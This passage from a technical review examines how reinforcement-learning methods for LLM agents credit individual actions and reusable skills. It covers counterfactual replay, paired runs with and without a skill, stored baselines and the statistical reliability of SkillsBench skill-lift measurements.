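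*Visual Causal-chain Bookmarking* (2026) likewise says that COCOA gives less spurious credit because it uses rewarding events instead of states. An event can be identified by the size of its reward or by a description that the learner works out for itself. A description is better when different events give the same reward. If an apple and a door are each worth 1 point, for example, reward size can't distinguish them, though the key is relevant only to the door.

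### Replaying a run with the same luck

Li and colleagues argue that hindsight methods still confuse competence with luck because they credit each action in isolation and ignore how it combines with later ones. Their method treats the actions in a single run as players and calculates their Shapley values. To remove an action, it samples a replacement from the policy and replays the run in a simulator, reusing the recorded random events where possible.

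The main test, SkillLuck, has 100 steps, of which at most two matter. The first action leads to one of two branches. On the competence branch, the last action earns 1 point if correct and 0 if wrong. On the luck branch, a coin toss at the second step decides whether the agent gets about 1 point, and its later actions have no effect.

The credit can be worked out by hand for an agent that still acts at random, ignoring discounting and assuming that the coin toss stays the same whenever the agent stays on the luck branch:

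| Run | Score | Credit for first action | Credit for last action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competence branch, correct last action | 1 | +0.125 | +0.375 |
| Competence branch, wrong last action | 0 | −0.125 | −0.375 |
| Luck branch, coin pays | 1 | +0.25 | 0 |
| Luck branch, coin doesn't pay | 0 | −0.25 | 0 |

In the top row, redrawing only the first action keeps the agent on the competence branch half the time, where it scores 1, and sends it to the luck branch half the time, where its expected score is 0.5. The average is 0.75, so the first action contributes 0.25. If the last action has already been redrawn, the expected score is 0.5 on either branch, so the first action contributes 0. The first action's Shapley value is the average of these two contributions, 0.125.

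An ordinary advantage correctly gives the last action on the luck branch zero credit. But while the agent acts at random, both branches have an average reward of 0.5, so the advantage also gives the first action zero credit on both branches. The state version of hindsight credit assignment fails because both branches end in the same observation. Of the methods Li and colleagues compared, only theirs both gave the first action more credit on a successful competence run than on the luck branch and gave the last action on the luck branch zero credit.

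The credits in the table match that ranking if we average over the coin toss, which brings the first action's credit on the luck branch to zero. In a single lucky win, however, the first action gets 0.25, twice as much as in a win through competence. The credit for a single run can therefore still include luck, which averaging removes.

The method also helped in training, mainly when rewards were noisy. Li and colleagues compared it with ten others over 50 training runs for each setting. Without noise, several older methods did as well or better. They then added random noise with a standard deviation of 3 to every reward, which made the noise in a run's total about 30 times the largest reward. With this noise, their method succeeded more often than all the others. In a similar test where only the first of 100 actions mattered, it succeeded in every run, while two standard algorithms succeeded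 in about 58% and 5% of runs.

Each replay takes as much simulation as an ordinary run. In SkillLuck, one replay per run was enough and the method needed at most a quarter as many episodes, so it saved simulation overall. In a third test, where the agent had to get up to 25 actions right in a row, 16 replays per run used more simulation than the method saved. The method also worked there only when combined with a scheme for practising the most important stretches of earlier runs.

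### Why shared noise cancels

Suppose $Y$ is the actual score and $Y'$ the counterfactual one, both with variance $\sigma^2$ and with correlation $\rho$. The variance of their difference is

$$\operatorname{Var}(Y - Y') = 2\sigma^2(1 - \rho)$$

With separate random draws, $\rho$ is 0 and the noise of both runs adds up. If both scores depend on the same draws, $\rho$ can be close to 1 and nearly all the noise cancels.

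Li and colleagues describe a game that awards 100 points if a coin lands heads, plus 1 point if the agent chooses the better of two actions. If each action gets its own coin toss, the better action's score minus the worse one's is −99, 1 or 101 points, with a standard deviation of about 71. Measuring the 1-point effect with a standard error of half a point would then take 20,000 pairs of games. If both actions get the same toss, the difference is always 1, so one pair is enough.

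The simulation reuses a recorded random event only while the replayed run has the same state and action as the original, and otherwise draws a new one. In the coin game, a different action would trigger a new toss and bring back all the noise. The method works best when few actions change, the environment is nearly deterministic, or the important random events happened before the change.

### What each method has to know

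Li and colleagues' method has the strongest requirement, a simulator that can return to any recorded state. It also assumes that random events at different steps are independent. CCA needs no simulator or model of the environment, but it relies on the hindsight network to extract information that explains the result without revealing the action. Hindsight credit assignment and COCOA also need no simulator, but they must estimate the probabilities of actions or rewards, and errors in these estimates cause errors in the credit.

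As with a skill's success rates, even perfect knowledge of these probabilities may not determine what would have happened in one particular run. Mesnard and colleagues borrow an example in which a player guesses the result of a fair coin toss and wins half the time with either guess. The player might win when the guess is right, so changing the guess would have reversed the result. Or the player might win whenever the coin lands heads, regardless of the guess, so the result would have been the same. Both explanations predict the same win rate with either guess, however often one plays. Under Li and colleagues' rule, the coin would be tossed again after a changed guess, so the player would have had a one-half chance of winning.

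Mesnard and colleagues argue that this ambiguity does not harm learning, which requires only the average effect. But because of it, a claim about why a particular run succeeded depends partly on assumptions that records of ordinary runs cannot test.

An action's credit, like a skill's, also depends on what replaces it. Li and colleagues calculated the credit for each step of a 13-step run in which the agent fetches a key, unlocks a door and walks to a goal. When they replaced the agent's actions with random ones, all steps got nearly equal credit. When they used a navigator that heads straight for the goal and ignores walls, the steps after the door got almost none, because the navigator would have made the same moves.

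### From single actions to whole skills

CCA's condition also applies to skills if we treat adding a skill to the context as the action. In ALFWorld, the baseline may use the apple's location at the start of the run, because the skill can't have changed it. The baseline must not use the number of cupboards the agent opened before finding the apple. If the skill works by shortening the search, a baseline that uses the search's length will subtract the skill's own contribution.

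COCOA's coefficient also works for skills if the system sometimes leaves the skill out. Suppose the retriever includes a skill in a random half of the runs on a task, and the agent succeeds 60% of the time with it and 40% without it. The overall success rate is 50%, so the skill's coefficient for success is 0.6/0.5 − 1 = +0.2. If the retriever always includes the skill, the coefficient is zero whatever the skill does, as with COMA's baseline. The retriever also has to choose randomly within each task, or easy tasks would distort the coefficient as they distort shared credit.

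Judging a finished run in hindsight, as MASkills does, can't replace such a comparison. *From Reasoning to Agentic* warns that in HCAPO, a similar method, knowing the outcome doesn't by itself separate luck from contribution. A judge who knows that Alice's team won still has to work out whether it would have won without her.

A separate run without the skill meets CCA's condition without a hindsight network, because the run contains no information about what the agent did with the skill. Li, Tian and colleagues argue similarly that in CCPO, the Solver's solo score is a valid baseline for the Thinker because the Solver produces it without seeing the Thinker's message.

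But a separate run also has its own luck. In a text game, the learner can start both runs from the same state, with every object in the same place, which cancels this part of the luck. The language model's random choices are harder to match. Once the skill changes the agent's first action, the two runs are in different situations, so using the same random numbers no longer ensures similar luck.

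## Rewards built from runs with and without a skill

Repeating such comparisons over several tasks reduces the effect of luck. SkillMaster does this for every edit to its skill library. Its agent attempts the same tasks with the old library and the new one, using the same weights.

### Trying an edit on four related tasks

The agent reviews each training run and may then edit the library. The prompt warns it that success alone is no reason to leave the library unchanged and that failure alone is no reason to change it. If the agent makes an edit, the system tests it:

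1. It picks four probe tasks related to the one the agent has just attempted. On ALFWorld they come from the same family of tasks, such as heating something, and on WebShop from the same category of product.
2. The agent attempts each probe task with the old library.
3. The agent attempts the same four tasks with a temporary copy of the library that includes the edit.
4. The system scores all eight runs and calculates the edit's utility.
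5. It stores the edit if the utility is above zero and discards it otherwise.

A failed run scores 0. A successful run scores 1 plus the share of the allowed steps that it left unused:

$$\text{score} = \mathbf{1}[\text{success}] \left(1 + \frac{M - \text{steps}}{M}\right)$$

Here $M$ is the maximum number of steps. Let $\delta_i$ be the change in score on probe $i$, $w$ the number of probes that improved and $\ell$ the number that got worse. The utility is

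$$U = \frac{1}{4}\sum_{i=1}^{4} \delta_i + 0.3 \cdot \frac{w - \ell}{4}$$

For example, with a limit of 50 steps:

| Probe | Old library | Score | New library | Score | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Fails | 0 | 40 steps | 1.2 | +1.2 |
| 2 | 30 steps | 1.4 | 25 steps | 1.5 | +0.1 |
| 3 | 20 steps | 1.6 | 20 steps | 1.6 | 0 |
| 4 | Fails | 0 | Fails | 0 | 0 |

The mean change is 0.325. Two probes improved and none got worse, which adds 0.3 × 2/4 = 0.15. The utility is 0.475, so the system keeps the edit.

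Yang and colleagues added the second term so that one unusual probe would not decide the result. It offers little protection against a lucky success, which is worth at least one point. Suppose one probe goes from failure to a success on the last step, and the other three each take one step longer. The utility is still 0.085, so the system keeps the edit. For small changes in speed, however, the second term dominates. An edit that saves ten steps on one probe and adds one step to each of two others has a utility of −0.035, so the system discards it even though it saves eight steps overall. An edit that changes nothing can also get a positive utility, because two runs of the same task differ by chance.

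The agent also learns to edit from the utility. It attempts each training task eight times and makes an editing decision after each attempt. The reward for each decision is the utility plus a small bonus or penalty for the format of the edit, and GRPO compares the eight rewards. Comparison with the old library determines whether an edit stays, while comparison with the average of the eight rewards determines whether the agent becomes more likely to write similar edits. If that average were 0.6, the edit in the table would enter the library, but training would make the agent less likely to write it again.

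If the agent leaves the library alone, no probes run, so it presumably earns only the format bonus. An agent whose edits tend to do harm can then get more reward by not editing. This may partly explain why edits became rare late in training, although a library with fewer gaps would have the same effect.

The probes can miss some of an edit's effects. All four come from one task family, even when the agent labels the skill as general, for use on every kind of task, so a skill that helps with heating but interferes with cleaning could pass. If the agent doesn't retrieve the edited skill on a probe, that probe measures only random variation. If two attempts lead to edits with the same advice and the system tests both against the same old library, both can pass even though the second adds nothing to the first.

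The tests also end with training. During evaluation the agent continues to edit, and every valid edit goes into the library unchecked.

### What the utility reward contributed

SkillMaster succeeded on 98.7% of ALFWorld tasks and 82.0% of WebShop tasks, averaged over three training runs. SkillRL, in which a stronger model writes the skills, reached 89.9% and 72.7%. On questions that require a search tool, the two differed by only 0.9 points.

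A fairer comparison is with an agent that started from the same fine-tuned model and used the initial library throughout. It reached 92.2% and 75.8%, so editing and its reward together added a little over 6 points on each benchmark. The extra review after each run does not explain this gain, since success rose by 0.8 points when Yang and colleagues added only the review to ordinary GRPO.

To test the utility reward, they removed it and let the agent keep editing. They report a clear drop on both benchmarks but show its size only in a chart. Randomly chosen probes also worked less well than probes from the same family, as one would expect if the reward depends on measuring an edit where it is relevant.

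The stored edits seem to have contributed little to the final scores. When Yang and colleagues replaced the trained agent's edited library with the original one, success fell only from 98.7% to 98.4% on ALFWorld and rose from 82.0% to 84.7% on WebShop. The agent could still edit during these tests, so it may have rewritten some of the missing skills. But the skills that had passed the probes were evidently not essential by then. They may have helped mainly earlier in training, by producing better runs for the policy to learn from.

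The probes lengthened each training step on ALFWorld by 32%, from 12.1 to 16.0 minutes. Yang and colleagues note that this overhead would grow with longer tasks and more frequent edits, and that their method needs tasks that fall into natural groups.

### Subtracting a stored score

SkillMaster measures its baseline again for every edit, whereas *CODESKILL* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measures it once and stores it. In CODESKILL, a small language model writes skills and maintains the library, and a larger one uses the skills for programming tasks such as fixing bugs. Training changes only the small model.

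Before training, the coding model attempts each task four times without skills, and the system stores the average score $b(x)$. With 660 tasks, this takes 2,640 runs. When the small model writes a skill, the system looks for tasks that match the skill's text, picks one and has the coding model attempt it once with the skill. The small model's reward is

$$R = 0.25\,Q + A\,\bigl(V - b(x)\bigr)$$

$V$ is the score of the run with the skill. $Q$ and $A$ are ratings between 0 and 1 from a language model judge. $Q$ rates the skill's text, and $A$ rates how well the run matched the skill's conditions and followed its instructions.

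Suppose the coding model solved a task in one of its four attempts without skills, so $b(x)$ is 0.25. If it succeeds with the skill and $A$ is 0.8, the second term is 0.8 × 0.75 = +0.6. If it fails with the same $A$, the term is −0.2. If it solved the task in all four attempts without skills, the second term is 0 when it succeeds with the skill, so the reward is just the rating for quality.

The subtraction is necessary because GRPO compares six skills at a time, and the system may test each on a different task. Without $b(x)$, a useless skill tested on an easy task would usually score higher than a useful one tested on a hard task.

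Li and colleagues multiply by $A$ because the coding model may succeed without following the skill. But multiplying by $A$ can bring back false credit that the subtraction removed. Suppose a skill has no effect on a task that the coding model solves half the time. The model follows the skill while the work goes smoothly and abandons it when something goes wrong, so $A$ is 0.9 in successful runs and 0.5 in failed ones. The second term then averages 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.5 − 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = +0.1, though it should be zero. The multiplication also shrinks the penalty for a skill that distracts the model, because a distracted model may not follow the skill. Li and colleagues describe the formula as a practical proxy for a skill's credit.

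They also acknowledge that the reward from these runs is noisy. During the last stage of training, the average reward rose from 0.004 in the first 20 steps to 0.158 around step 190, so the small model did learn to write skills that improved on the stored scores.

Average success over four sets of test tasks was as follows:

| Source of skills | Average success |
|---|---|
| None | 29.3% |
| Small model before reinforcement learning | 34.5% |
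| GPT-5.4-mini, following fixed prompts | 35.3% |
| Small model after reinforcement learning | 40.4% |

Reinforcement learning added 5.8 points. It is unclear how much of this gain came from comparing scores with and without skills and how much came from the judge's quality ratings, because Li and colleagues' ablations remove parts of the library's upkeep but leave the reward unchanged.

### When a stored baseline goes stale

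A stored score is a valid baseline only while everything except the skill stays the same. This holds during CODESKILL's training because the coding model's weights never change. If that model were learning too, its success rate without skills might rise from 40% to 60% after the system stored the baseline. A useless skill would then appear to add 20 points. If a software update made the tasks harder, a useful skill could appear harmful. Changing the model, prompt, tools or step limit would cause the same problem.

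Bad luck in the stored runs also persists. If the coding model solves a task half the time, it has a 31% chance of succeeding at most once in four attempts. The stored baseline is then at least 25 points too low, so every skill the system tests on this task gets at least 25 points too much before multiplication by $A$. SkillMaster makes new baseline runs for each edit, so its errors tend to cancel over many edits.

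The skill's effect can change too. In *SkillScaffold*, Zhong, Wang and colleagues (2026) grouped tasks by how many of four attempts without skills succeeded. Candidate skills helped on average when only a minority of the attempts succeeded, and did harm when most or all succeeded. A credit that was accurate early in training can therefore be too high later.

A learner can avoid a stale baseline by doing the runs with and without the skill in the same training step. SkillC does this, though for a different purpose.

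### Learning to succeed without the skill

*SKILLC* (Lin, Kuai and colleagues, 2026) is designed to train an agent that needs no skills after training. It compares runs with and without a skill to measure how much the policy still depends on it, then gives extra weight to successes without the skill.

By default, the agent attempts each training task four times with a skill and four times without it, using the same weights. The gap $\Delta$ is the average score with the skill minus the average without it. With only four runs on each side and a success rate near 50%, one measurement of the gap has a standard error of about 35 points, so SkillC smooths it over successive updates. Leaving out some minor adjustments, the advantage of run $i$ is

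$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \mu}{\sigma} + 0.4 \left( \frac{R_i - \mu_c}{\sigma_c} \pm \lambda \max(\Delta, 0) \right)$$

The first fraction compares the run with runs of both kinds. The second compares it only with runs under the same condition $c$ (with or without the skill). The last term is positive for runs without the skill and negative for runs with it. Its weight $\lambda$ is between 0 and 1 and falls as the policy depends less on the skill.

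Suppose three of the four runs with the skill succeed, but only one of the four without it. The gap is 0.5. With $\lambda = 1$, no smoothing and only these eight runs in the batch, the advantages are:

| Run | Ordinary GRPO | SkillC |
|---|---|---|
| Success with the skill | +1.00 | +1.03 |
| Failure with the skill | −1.00 | −1.89 |
| Success without the skill | +1.00 | +1.89 |
| Failure without the skill | −1.00 | −1.03 |

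A success without the skill now counts for nearly twice as much as a success with it. When the gap closes, the last term disappears.

SkillC gives no reward to the skill itself. Lin and colleagues contrast this with D2Skill, which uses the same gap between runs with and without the skill to give a bonus to runs that use it. SkillC reached 90.6% on ALFWorld without any skills, the same score D2Skill reached with its skills.

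SkillC also uses the gap to withdraw skills. Every ten training steps, it measures success with and without the skill for each of ALFWorld's six task types. As the gap shrinks, fewer runs get the skill. When the smoothed gap for a type falls below zero, SkillC withdraws that skill permanently. Lin and colleagues' settings also limit the number of active skills to six, then three and finally none, although they call the schedule wholly data-driven.

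SKILL0, an earlier method that withdraws skills on a fixed schedule, reached 85.9% on ALFWorld and 70.9% on WebShop. SkillC reached 90.6% and 74.0%. Its success on ALFWorld fell to 87.3% when Lin and colleagues gave all runs of a task the same condition, and to 88.4% when they kept the paired runs but put both kinds on one scale.

These results support using paired runs, with two reservations. Setting the initial value of the smoothed gap too high caused the largest drop in the same test, to 87.1%, so this one starting value mattered about as much as pairing. And GiGPO, a reinforcement learning method that uses no skills, reached 90.8% on ALFWorld in the same comparison.

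The average also hides large differences between types of task:

| Task type | SKILL0 | SkillC | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Place one object | 100.0% | 88.5% | −11.5 pp |
| Look at an object under a lamp | 84.6% | 78.6% | −6.0 pp |
| Clean | 91.1% | 91.2% | +0.1 pp |
| Heat | 84.2% | 94.7% | +10.5 pp |
| Cool | 88.9% | 100.0% | +11.1 pp |
| Place two objects | 55.5% | 88.9% | +33.4 pp |

Lin and colleagues attribute the losses to a weak signal. Early in training, the agent with the skill already completed 80 to 90% of the tasks in the first three rows, so the gap was small. Noise can then push the measured gap below zero and make SkillC withdraw a skill too soon, and SkillC cannot restore it. SkillC gained most on the task types where the agent started below 50%.

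Training needs no extra runs because it splits the usual eight, but the regular checks do need some. A training step took 26% longer than with ordinary GRPO at step 50 and 21% longer at step 150.

### Replacing the effect with something cheaper

Comparisons between runs take a lot of compute if there are many skills to test. Zhong and colleagues measured the reliability of these comparisons with four candidate skills per task. One run with each candidate and one without any makes five runs per task. When they estimated each effect twice in this way, the two estimates had opposite signs in 23% of cases. With eight times as many runs, or 40 per task, this still happened in 16% of cases. Three systems therefore measure something else instead of testing each skill in new runs.

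### Retrieval and changes in behaviour

*EASE* (Xiong and Tan, 2026) trains a curator, a language model that adds, revises and deletes skills in a library for other models whose weights stay fixed. During training, the curator works through ten related tasks and may edit the library after each. It gets one reward for the whole sequence. The reward gives equal weight to the success rate on tasks two to ten and the correct execution of editing commands, and much less to the library's compactness and the quality of the edits. On its own, this reward would credit all the edits together, so EASE uses two tests to choose which edits to train on.

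The first test checks whether any later task would retrieve a skill that the edit touched. If the curator deleted a skill, the system restores it in a copy of the library and runs the same check. An edit fails if no later task would have retrieved either the old or the new version of the skill.

The second test checks whether the agent behaved differently with skills. For each training task and model, the system stores four runs without skills. The distance between two runs is the number of actions one would have to insert, delete or replace to turn one into the other, divided by the length of the longer run. The deviation is

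$$D = \max\bigl(0,\; \bar d_{\text{skills}} - \bar d_{\text{free}}\bigr)$$

where $\bar d_{\text{skills}}$ is the average distance from the run with skills to the four stored runs, and $\bar d_{\text{free}}$ is the average distance between the stored runs themselves. If these are 0.40 and 0.30, the deviation is 0.10, which is above the threshold of 0.05. An edit passes if at least one later task that involves the edited skill exceeds the threshold. Every edit that passes then gets the advantage of the whole sequence.

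A useless edit can pass both tests. Suppose the curator corrects a spelling mistake in one skill, and the agent retrieves it together with another skill that sends the agent straight to the fridge. The other skill changes the agent's behaviour, but the spelling correction passes too. If the sequence goes well, training encourages the curator to make more corrections like it.

The second test can also reject a very useful edit. Suppose two of the four stored runs succeed by the same route and the other two fail by another, with a distance of $d$ between the routes. With the edited skill, the agent always takes the successful route, so the new runs are an average distance of $d/2$ from the stored runs. Four of the six pairs of stored runs differ, so the average distance between stored runs is $2d/3$. The deviation is therefore zero, even though success rose from 50% to 100%. The test cannot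 detect that the agent now does reliably what it previously did only half the time.

Xiong and Tan call their method "approximate temporal attribution". They state that the deviation reflects all the retrieved skills together and does not measure improvement or the effect of a single edit. They reuse stored runs only while the model and environment stay the same, so that the runs do not become outdated.

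Despite these limits, the tests are useful. Removing both lowered success on ALFWorld by 4.8 to 6.5 points for the three models used in training. The retrieval test alone recovered 3.5 to 4.4 points, and the behaviour test added another 1.3 to 2.1. Most of the benefit therefore came from ignoring edits that could not have affected any later task, which requires no extra runs by the agent. Training on a random selection of the same share of edits was no better than training on all of them.

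Xiong and Tan also measured the real effect of a sample of edits by running tasks with each edit and with the edit undone. EASE's edits raised success by 2.67 points on average, compared with 1.67 points for edits by curators that another method had trained separately for each model. They made 200 comparisons for each of the three models, so these averages amount to net gains of about 16 and 10 successes in 600 comparisons, a difference of only about six tasks.

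These separately trained curators also show how much a skill's value depends on the model that uses it. When paired with a model they had not trained with, they did 2.3 to 10.0 points worse than the curator trained for that model. CODESKILL's skills raised a second coding model's success rate from 21.8% to 31.6%, but Li and colleagues did not compare them with skills from a small model trained for that second model.

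### Rescoring recorded runs

SkillScaffold uses one model both to attempt tasks and to write skills. For each training task, it makes four runs without a skill and writes four candidate skills based on them. It then calculates how likely the model would have been to write the same text in the recorded runs with each candidate in its context. For a run $\tau$ in which the model wrote $T$ tokens, the change is

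$$d(s, \tau) = \frac{1}{T} \left[ \log P(\tau \mid x, s) - \log P(\tau \mid x) \right]$$

$P$ covers only what the model wrote and takes the environment's replies as given. A positive $d$ means that skill $s$ makes the recorded run more likely. If all four runs succeeded, the skill's utility is the average of $d$. If all four failed, it is minus that average. If some succeeded and some failed, the utility is

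$$U(s) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\bar d_{\text{success}} - \tfrac{1}{2}\,\bar d_{\text{failure}}$$

Suppose a skill raises the average log-probability per token by 0.05 in the successful runs and lowers it by 0.08 in the failed ones. Its utility is 0.025 + 0.04 = 0.065. The system picks the candidate with the highest utility and makes four more runs with it, but if no utility is positive, it makes those runs without a skill. (On WebShop, a simpler version uses only one successful run and writes no skill if there is none.)

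This method measures whether a skill favours the model's past successes over its past failures, so it can undervalue a new solution. If all four runs found the apple after a long search, a skill with the instruction to look in the fridge first makes those long searches less likely, so its utility is negative even if it would save 20 steps.

When all four runs fail, almost any change in behaviour gives a skill positive utility. For example, a skill that told the model to write its thoughts in French would make the recorded English text less likely, so its utility would be positive even if it had no effect on success. In practice, the system used a skill on nearly all tasks where the first four runs had failed.

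Zhong and colleagues report that success on those tasks was 21.1 points higher in the next four runs, and they conclude that the skills can unlock solutions. Some of that gain would have occurred without the skills. If the model completes a task 20% of the time, it has a 41% chance of failing four times in a row, and it would still complete the task 20% of the time afterwards. The same selection effect may explain why success fell by 2.3 points on tasks where the first four runs had all succeeded.

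A separate test provides better evidence. Zhong and colleagues measured success in independent runs under four rules for using the same candidate skills:

| Rule | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Never use a skill | 61.8% |
| Use a random candidate | 60.1% |
| Always use the candidate with the highest utility | 63.0% |
| Use that candidate only if its utility is positive | 67.6% |

Picking the skill with the highest utility added 1.2 points over using no skill, which Zhong and colleagues call a modest gain. Most of the benefit came from using no skill when none had positive utility. They chose tasks where the candidate skills differed measurably, so the gain might be smaller on a typical set of tasks.

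The full system reached 94.8% on ALFWorld, with no skills at test time. Without the option to decline, it reached 85.8%, about the same as GRPO without any skills (85.6%). With randomly selected candidates, it reached 79.9%, so training with badly chosen skills was worse than training with none.

SkillScaffold needs no new runs to compare candidates, and the four initial runs also serve as training data. However, the model must process each recorded run again with every candidate. The comparison stays current because the current policy produces both the runs and the probabilities.

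### Asking a language model

MASkills relies on a language model's estimate of what each skill contributed to a run.

Suppose a skill includes the instruction to search closed containers first, and the agent finds the apple in the first cupboard it opens. The record contains the instruction, the matching action and the success, so the judge may well credit the skill. But the skill made no difference if the agent nearly always starts with that cupboard anyway, and the record of one run doesn't show what the agent usually does. The judge may also undervalue a warning that works, because the mistake it prevented never appears in the record.

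CODESKILL asks its judge only to rate how closely the run followed the skill, which can be checked against the run's record. It measures the skill's effect as the difference between the run's score and the stored score.

### The methods compared

The table leaves out the periodic checks and final tests that some of these systems also run.

| Method | Comparison used | Extra runs needed | Main weakness |
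|---|---|---|---|
| SkillMaster | Four related tasks with the old and the new library | Eight per edit | Four pairs of runs leave much to chance |
| CODESKILL | One run with the skill and a stored average without skills | Four per task in advance, then one per skill | The stored average is wrong if the policy or environment changes |
| SkillC | Runs with and without the skill in the same training step | None, because it splits the usual eight | The signal is weak where the agent already succeeds |
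| EASE | Retrieval of the edited skill, and distance from stored runs without skills | Four per task and model in advance | A change in behaviour may be no improvement, or may come from another skill |
| SkillScaffold | Likelihood of recorded runs with and without the skill | None | It favours any change after failures and can reject new solutions |
| MASkills | A language model's judgement of one run | None | The judge does not know how the agent performs without the skill |

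## How far a with-and-without comparison can be trusted

A difference between runs with and without a skill may be due to chance or to something else that changed along with the skill. Much of the evidence on both problems comes from *SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a set of 87 tasks such as analysing earthquake data or filling in a spreadsheet. Each task has its own human-written skills and a program that grades the result.

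Li and colleagues tested 18 configurations, each a language model paired with a harness, the program that connects the model to its tools and skills. Each configuration attempted every task three times with the skills and three times without, for a total of 9,396 runs. The average success rate was 33.9% without skills and 50.5% with them, a lift of 16.6 percentage points. All 18 configurations improved, by 4.1 to 25.7 points.

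An ordinary skill would probably add less than the skills tested here, because these came from the top quarter by a quality score, and reviewers rejected tasks on which the skills made no measurable difference.

On SkillsBench, agents succeeded less often with skills they had written themselves than with no skills. Jiang and colleagues cite an average loss of 1.3 points, which comes from an early version of the benchmark. In the current version, the losses were 8.1, 11.3 and 11.5 points in the three configurations tested. Bad advice was one reason, but Li and colleagues also found that agents overlooked some of the skills and that writing skills sometimes got in the way of solving the task.

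It is hard to tell whether self-written skills have become worse, because the benchmark has changed. *Evolve Where It Matters* (2026) notes that only 79 of the current 87 tasks were in an earlier set of 86, and that some of those 79 now have different instructions, skills or environments.

### Gains and losses beyond chance

Success was lower with skills than without on 13 of the 87 tasks. Zhang and Long (2026), in *What Does Skill Lift Actually Measure?*, checked whether such losses are real. They analysed 7,554 public SkillsBench runs from 28 configurations, covering 83 of the tasks. They grouped the runs into 1,421 cells, each containing one configuration's runs on one task, with at most three runs per condition. The average lift was 18.7 points, which differs slightly from the official figure because it comes from a different selection of runs.

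| Average score without skills | Cells | Lower with skills | Same | Higher with skills |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 823 | 0 | 458 | 365 |
| Between 0 and 1 | 339 | 103 | 54 | 182 |
| 1 | 259 | 66 | 193 | 0 |
| All cells | 1,421 | 169 | 705 | 547 |

The agent failed every run without skills in the first row, so adding skills could not lower its score. In the third row it passed every run without skills, which left no room for a gain, and one failure in three runs with skills was enough to produce a loss of 33 points.

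Zhang and Long used a permutation test to separate real effects from chance. If skills make no difference, it doesn't matter which runs are labeled "with skills" and which "without". The test therefore shuffles the labels many times and counts how often chance alone gives a lift as large as the observed one.

Suppose all three runs with skills succeed and all three without fail. There are 20 ways to divide six runs into two groups of three. One of them gives a lift of +100 points and another gives −100, so chance alone would produce a difference this large 10% of the time. Even the most extreme result possible in one cell is therefore inconclusive. If a second configuration shows the same pattern on the task, the probability falls to 2 in 400, or 0.5%.

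Zhang and Long therefore tested each task as a whole. They shuffled the labels within each of its cells and recalculated the task's average lift, repeating this 100,000 times. Because 83 tests will produce some small probabilities by chance, they also applied a correction that limits the expected share of false findings among the significant results to 10%.

Skills produced a significant gain on 26 of the 83 tasks and a significant loss on none. Seventeen tasks had a negative average lift, but even the strongest of these results had a 15% probability under chance alone. The lowest lift was −13.6 points, on an exam-scheduling task where three cells had a loss, one had a gain and seven had no change. On a task about clustering observations of clouds on Mars, the lift was +38.1 points in one batch of runs and −28.2 in a second batch, which used the same skill files but different configurations.

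The 169 cells with a loss are also fewer than one would expect if skills did nothing, since shuffling the labels produced about 328 on average. This doesn't show that all the skills were harmless, because a mixture of many useful skills and a few harmful ones could also produce a total below 328.

This test could miss a substantial loss on a task. Zhang and Long estimate that three runs per condition in each of 18 configurations would reliably detect only a true loss of about 24 points or more, even without correcting for multiple tests. Ten runs per condition would lower that threshold to about 13 points.

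They also found a sign that some losses are real. They picked out cells where skills appeared to do harm, then checked a pair of runs from each cell that they had held out of the selection. The average loss shrank from 56.2 points to 9.9, with a 95% interval from 2.7 to 16.8, so luck had greatly exaggerated the losses. The remaining loss may mean that some skills are harmful in some configurations, or that a problem such as a server failure affected several runs under the same condition.

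### Differences other than the skill's advice

A significant lift can still mean something other than better guidance for the task. Zhang and Long compared the instructions, skills and grading programs, and found three tasks where the skill disclosed a grading requirement that the instructions left out:

| Task | Success without skills | Success with skills | Missing from the instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
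| Earthquake distances | 4.9% | 77.1% | The map projection to use |
| Protein data in a spreadsheet | 9.3% | 85.2% | The file must contain calculated values as well as formulas |
| Flood risk | 1.6% | 77.8% | The definition of a flood day |

In the earthquake task, the grader accepts an answer only within 0.01 km of its own. The distance to the same earthquake is 3,553 km along the Earth's surface, 4,153 km with one common map projection and 3,878 km with the projection the skill specifies, and only the last answer passes. For the protein task, Zhang and Long gave the grader two workbooks with identical formulas. The one with stored results passed all six tests, and the one without passed three. They established the flood case only by reading the code.

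These tasks make up 4% of the cells but 18% of the total lift, and removing them lowers the average from 18.7 to 16.1 points. Zhang and Long don't claim that disclosure explains all of the gain on these tasks, since the skills also contain broader advice. Separating the effect of disclosure from that of the advice would require new runs with complete instructions. Zhang and Long have published corrected instructions but haven't tested agents with them.

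Some runs "without skills" still had skills available, because the OpenHands harness has 48 of its own. Benchmark maintainers extracted the opening prompts of 190 OpenHands runs, and the built-in skills appeared in 155 of the 184 runs with task skills and in 4 of the 6 runs without. In those cases, the comparison measures what the task's skills add to the 48 built-in ones. The average lift for three models was 15.3 points in OpenHands and 20.9 in the harnesses made by the models' own developers. The built-in skills may partly explain the smaller lift in OpenHands, but three models are too few to tell.

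Runs that hit the time limit are another possible source of error. SkillsBench counts such a run as a failure only if no completed run is available to replace it. In the batch where Zhang and Long could check, 9.0% of runs with skills timed out, compared with 7.1% of those without. If skills cause some of these timeouts, replacing the runs omits some failures that the skills caused and makes the lift slightly too high.

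SkillsBench also has no condition with neutral text of the same length as the skills. Li and colleagues acknowledge that part of the effect could come from the longer context.

### Choosing skills from noisy scores

Since skills may do harm in some cases, one might load them only where the agent needs help, such as where it scores below 80% without them. Zhang and Long applied this rule to the recorded runs, taking the score with skills where the rule loaded them and the score without skills elsewhere. The average was 2.9 points higher than when they always took the score with skills. When they shuffled the labels, which removes any real effect of the skills, the same rule gained 4.5 points.

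This false gain comes from using the same runs to make the decision and to score it. Suppose the agent has a 70% chance of success with or without the skill. Three runs without the skill all succeed with probability 0.7³ ≈ 0.34, in which case the rule skips the skill and takes the recorded score of 100%. Otherwise the rule loads the skill, and the expected score is 70%. The average is 0.34 × 100 + 0.66 × 70 ≈ 80%, so noise alone makes the rule appear to gain 10 points over the true rate of 70%.

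The recorded runs can almost never provide evidence against this rule. With at most three runs, each scored pass or fail, a score of at least 80% means that every run passed, so no score with the skill can be higher.

The cure is to score the decision on runs that played no part in making it. In the example, new runs would succeed 70% of the time whether the rule loaded the skill or not, so the false gain would disappear. Zhang and Long set aside one run per condition in each cell, applied the rule to the remaining runs and scored it on the ones they had set aside. They averaged the results over many random splits:

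| Rule | Gain on recorded runs | Gain with shuffled labels | Gain on held-out runs (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
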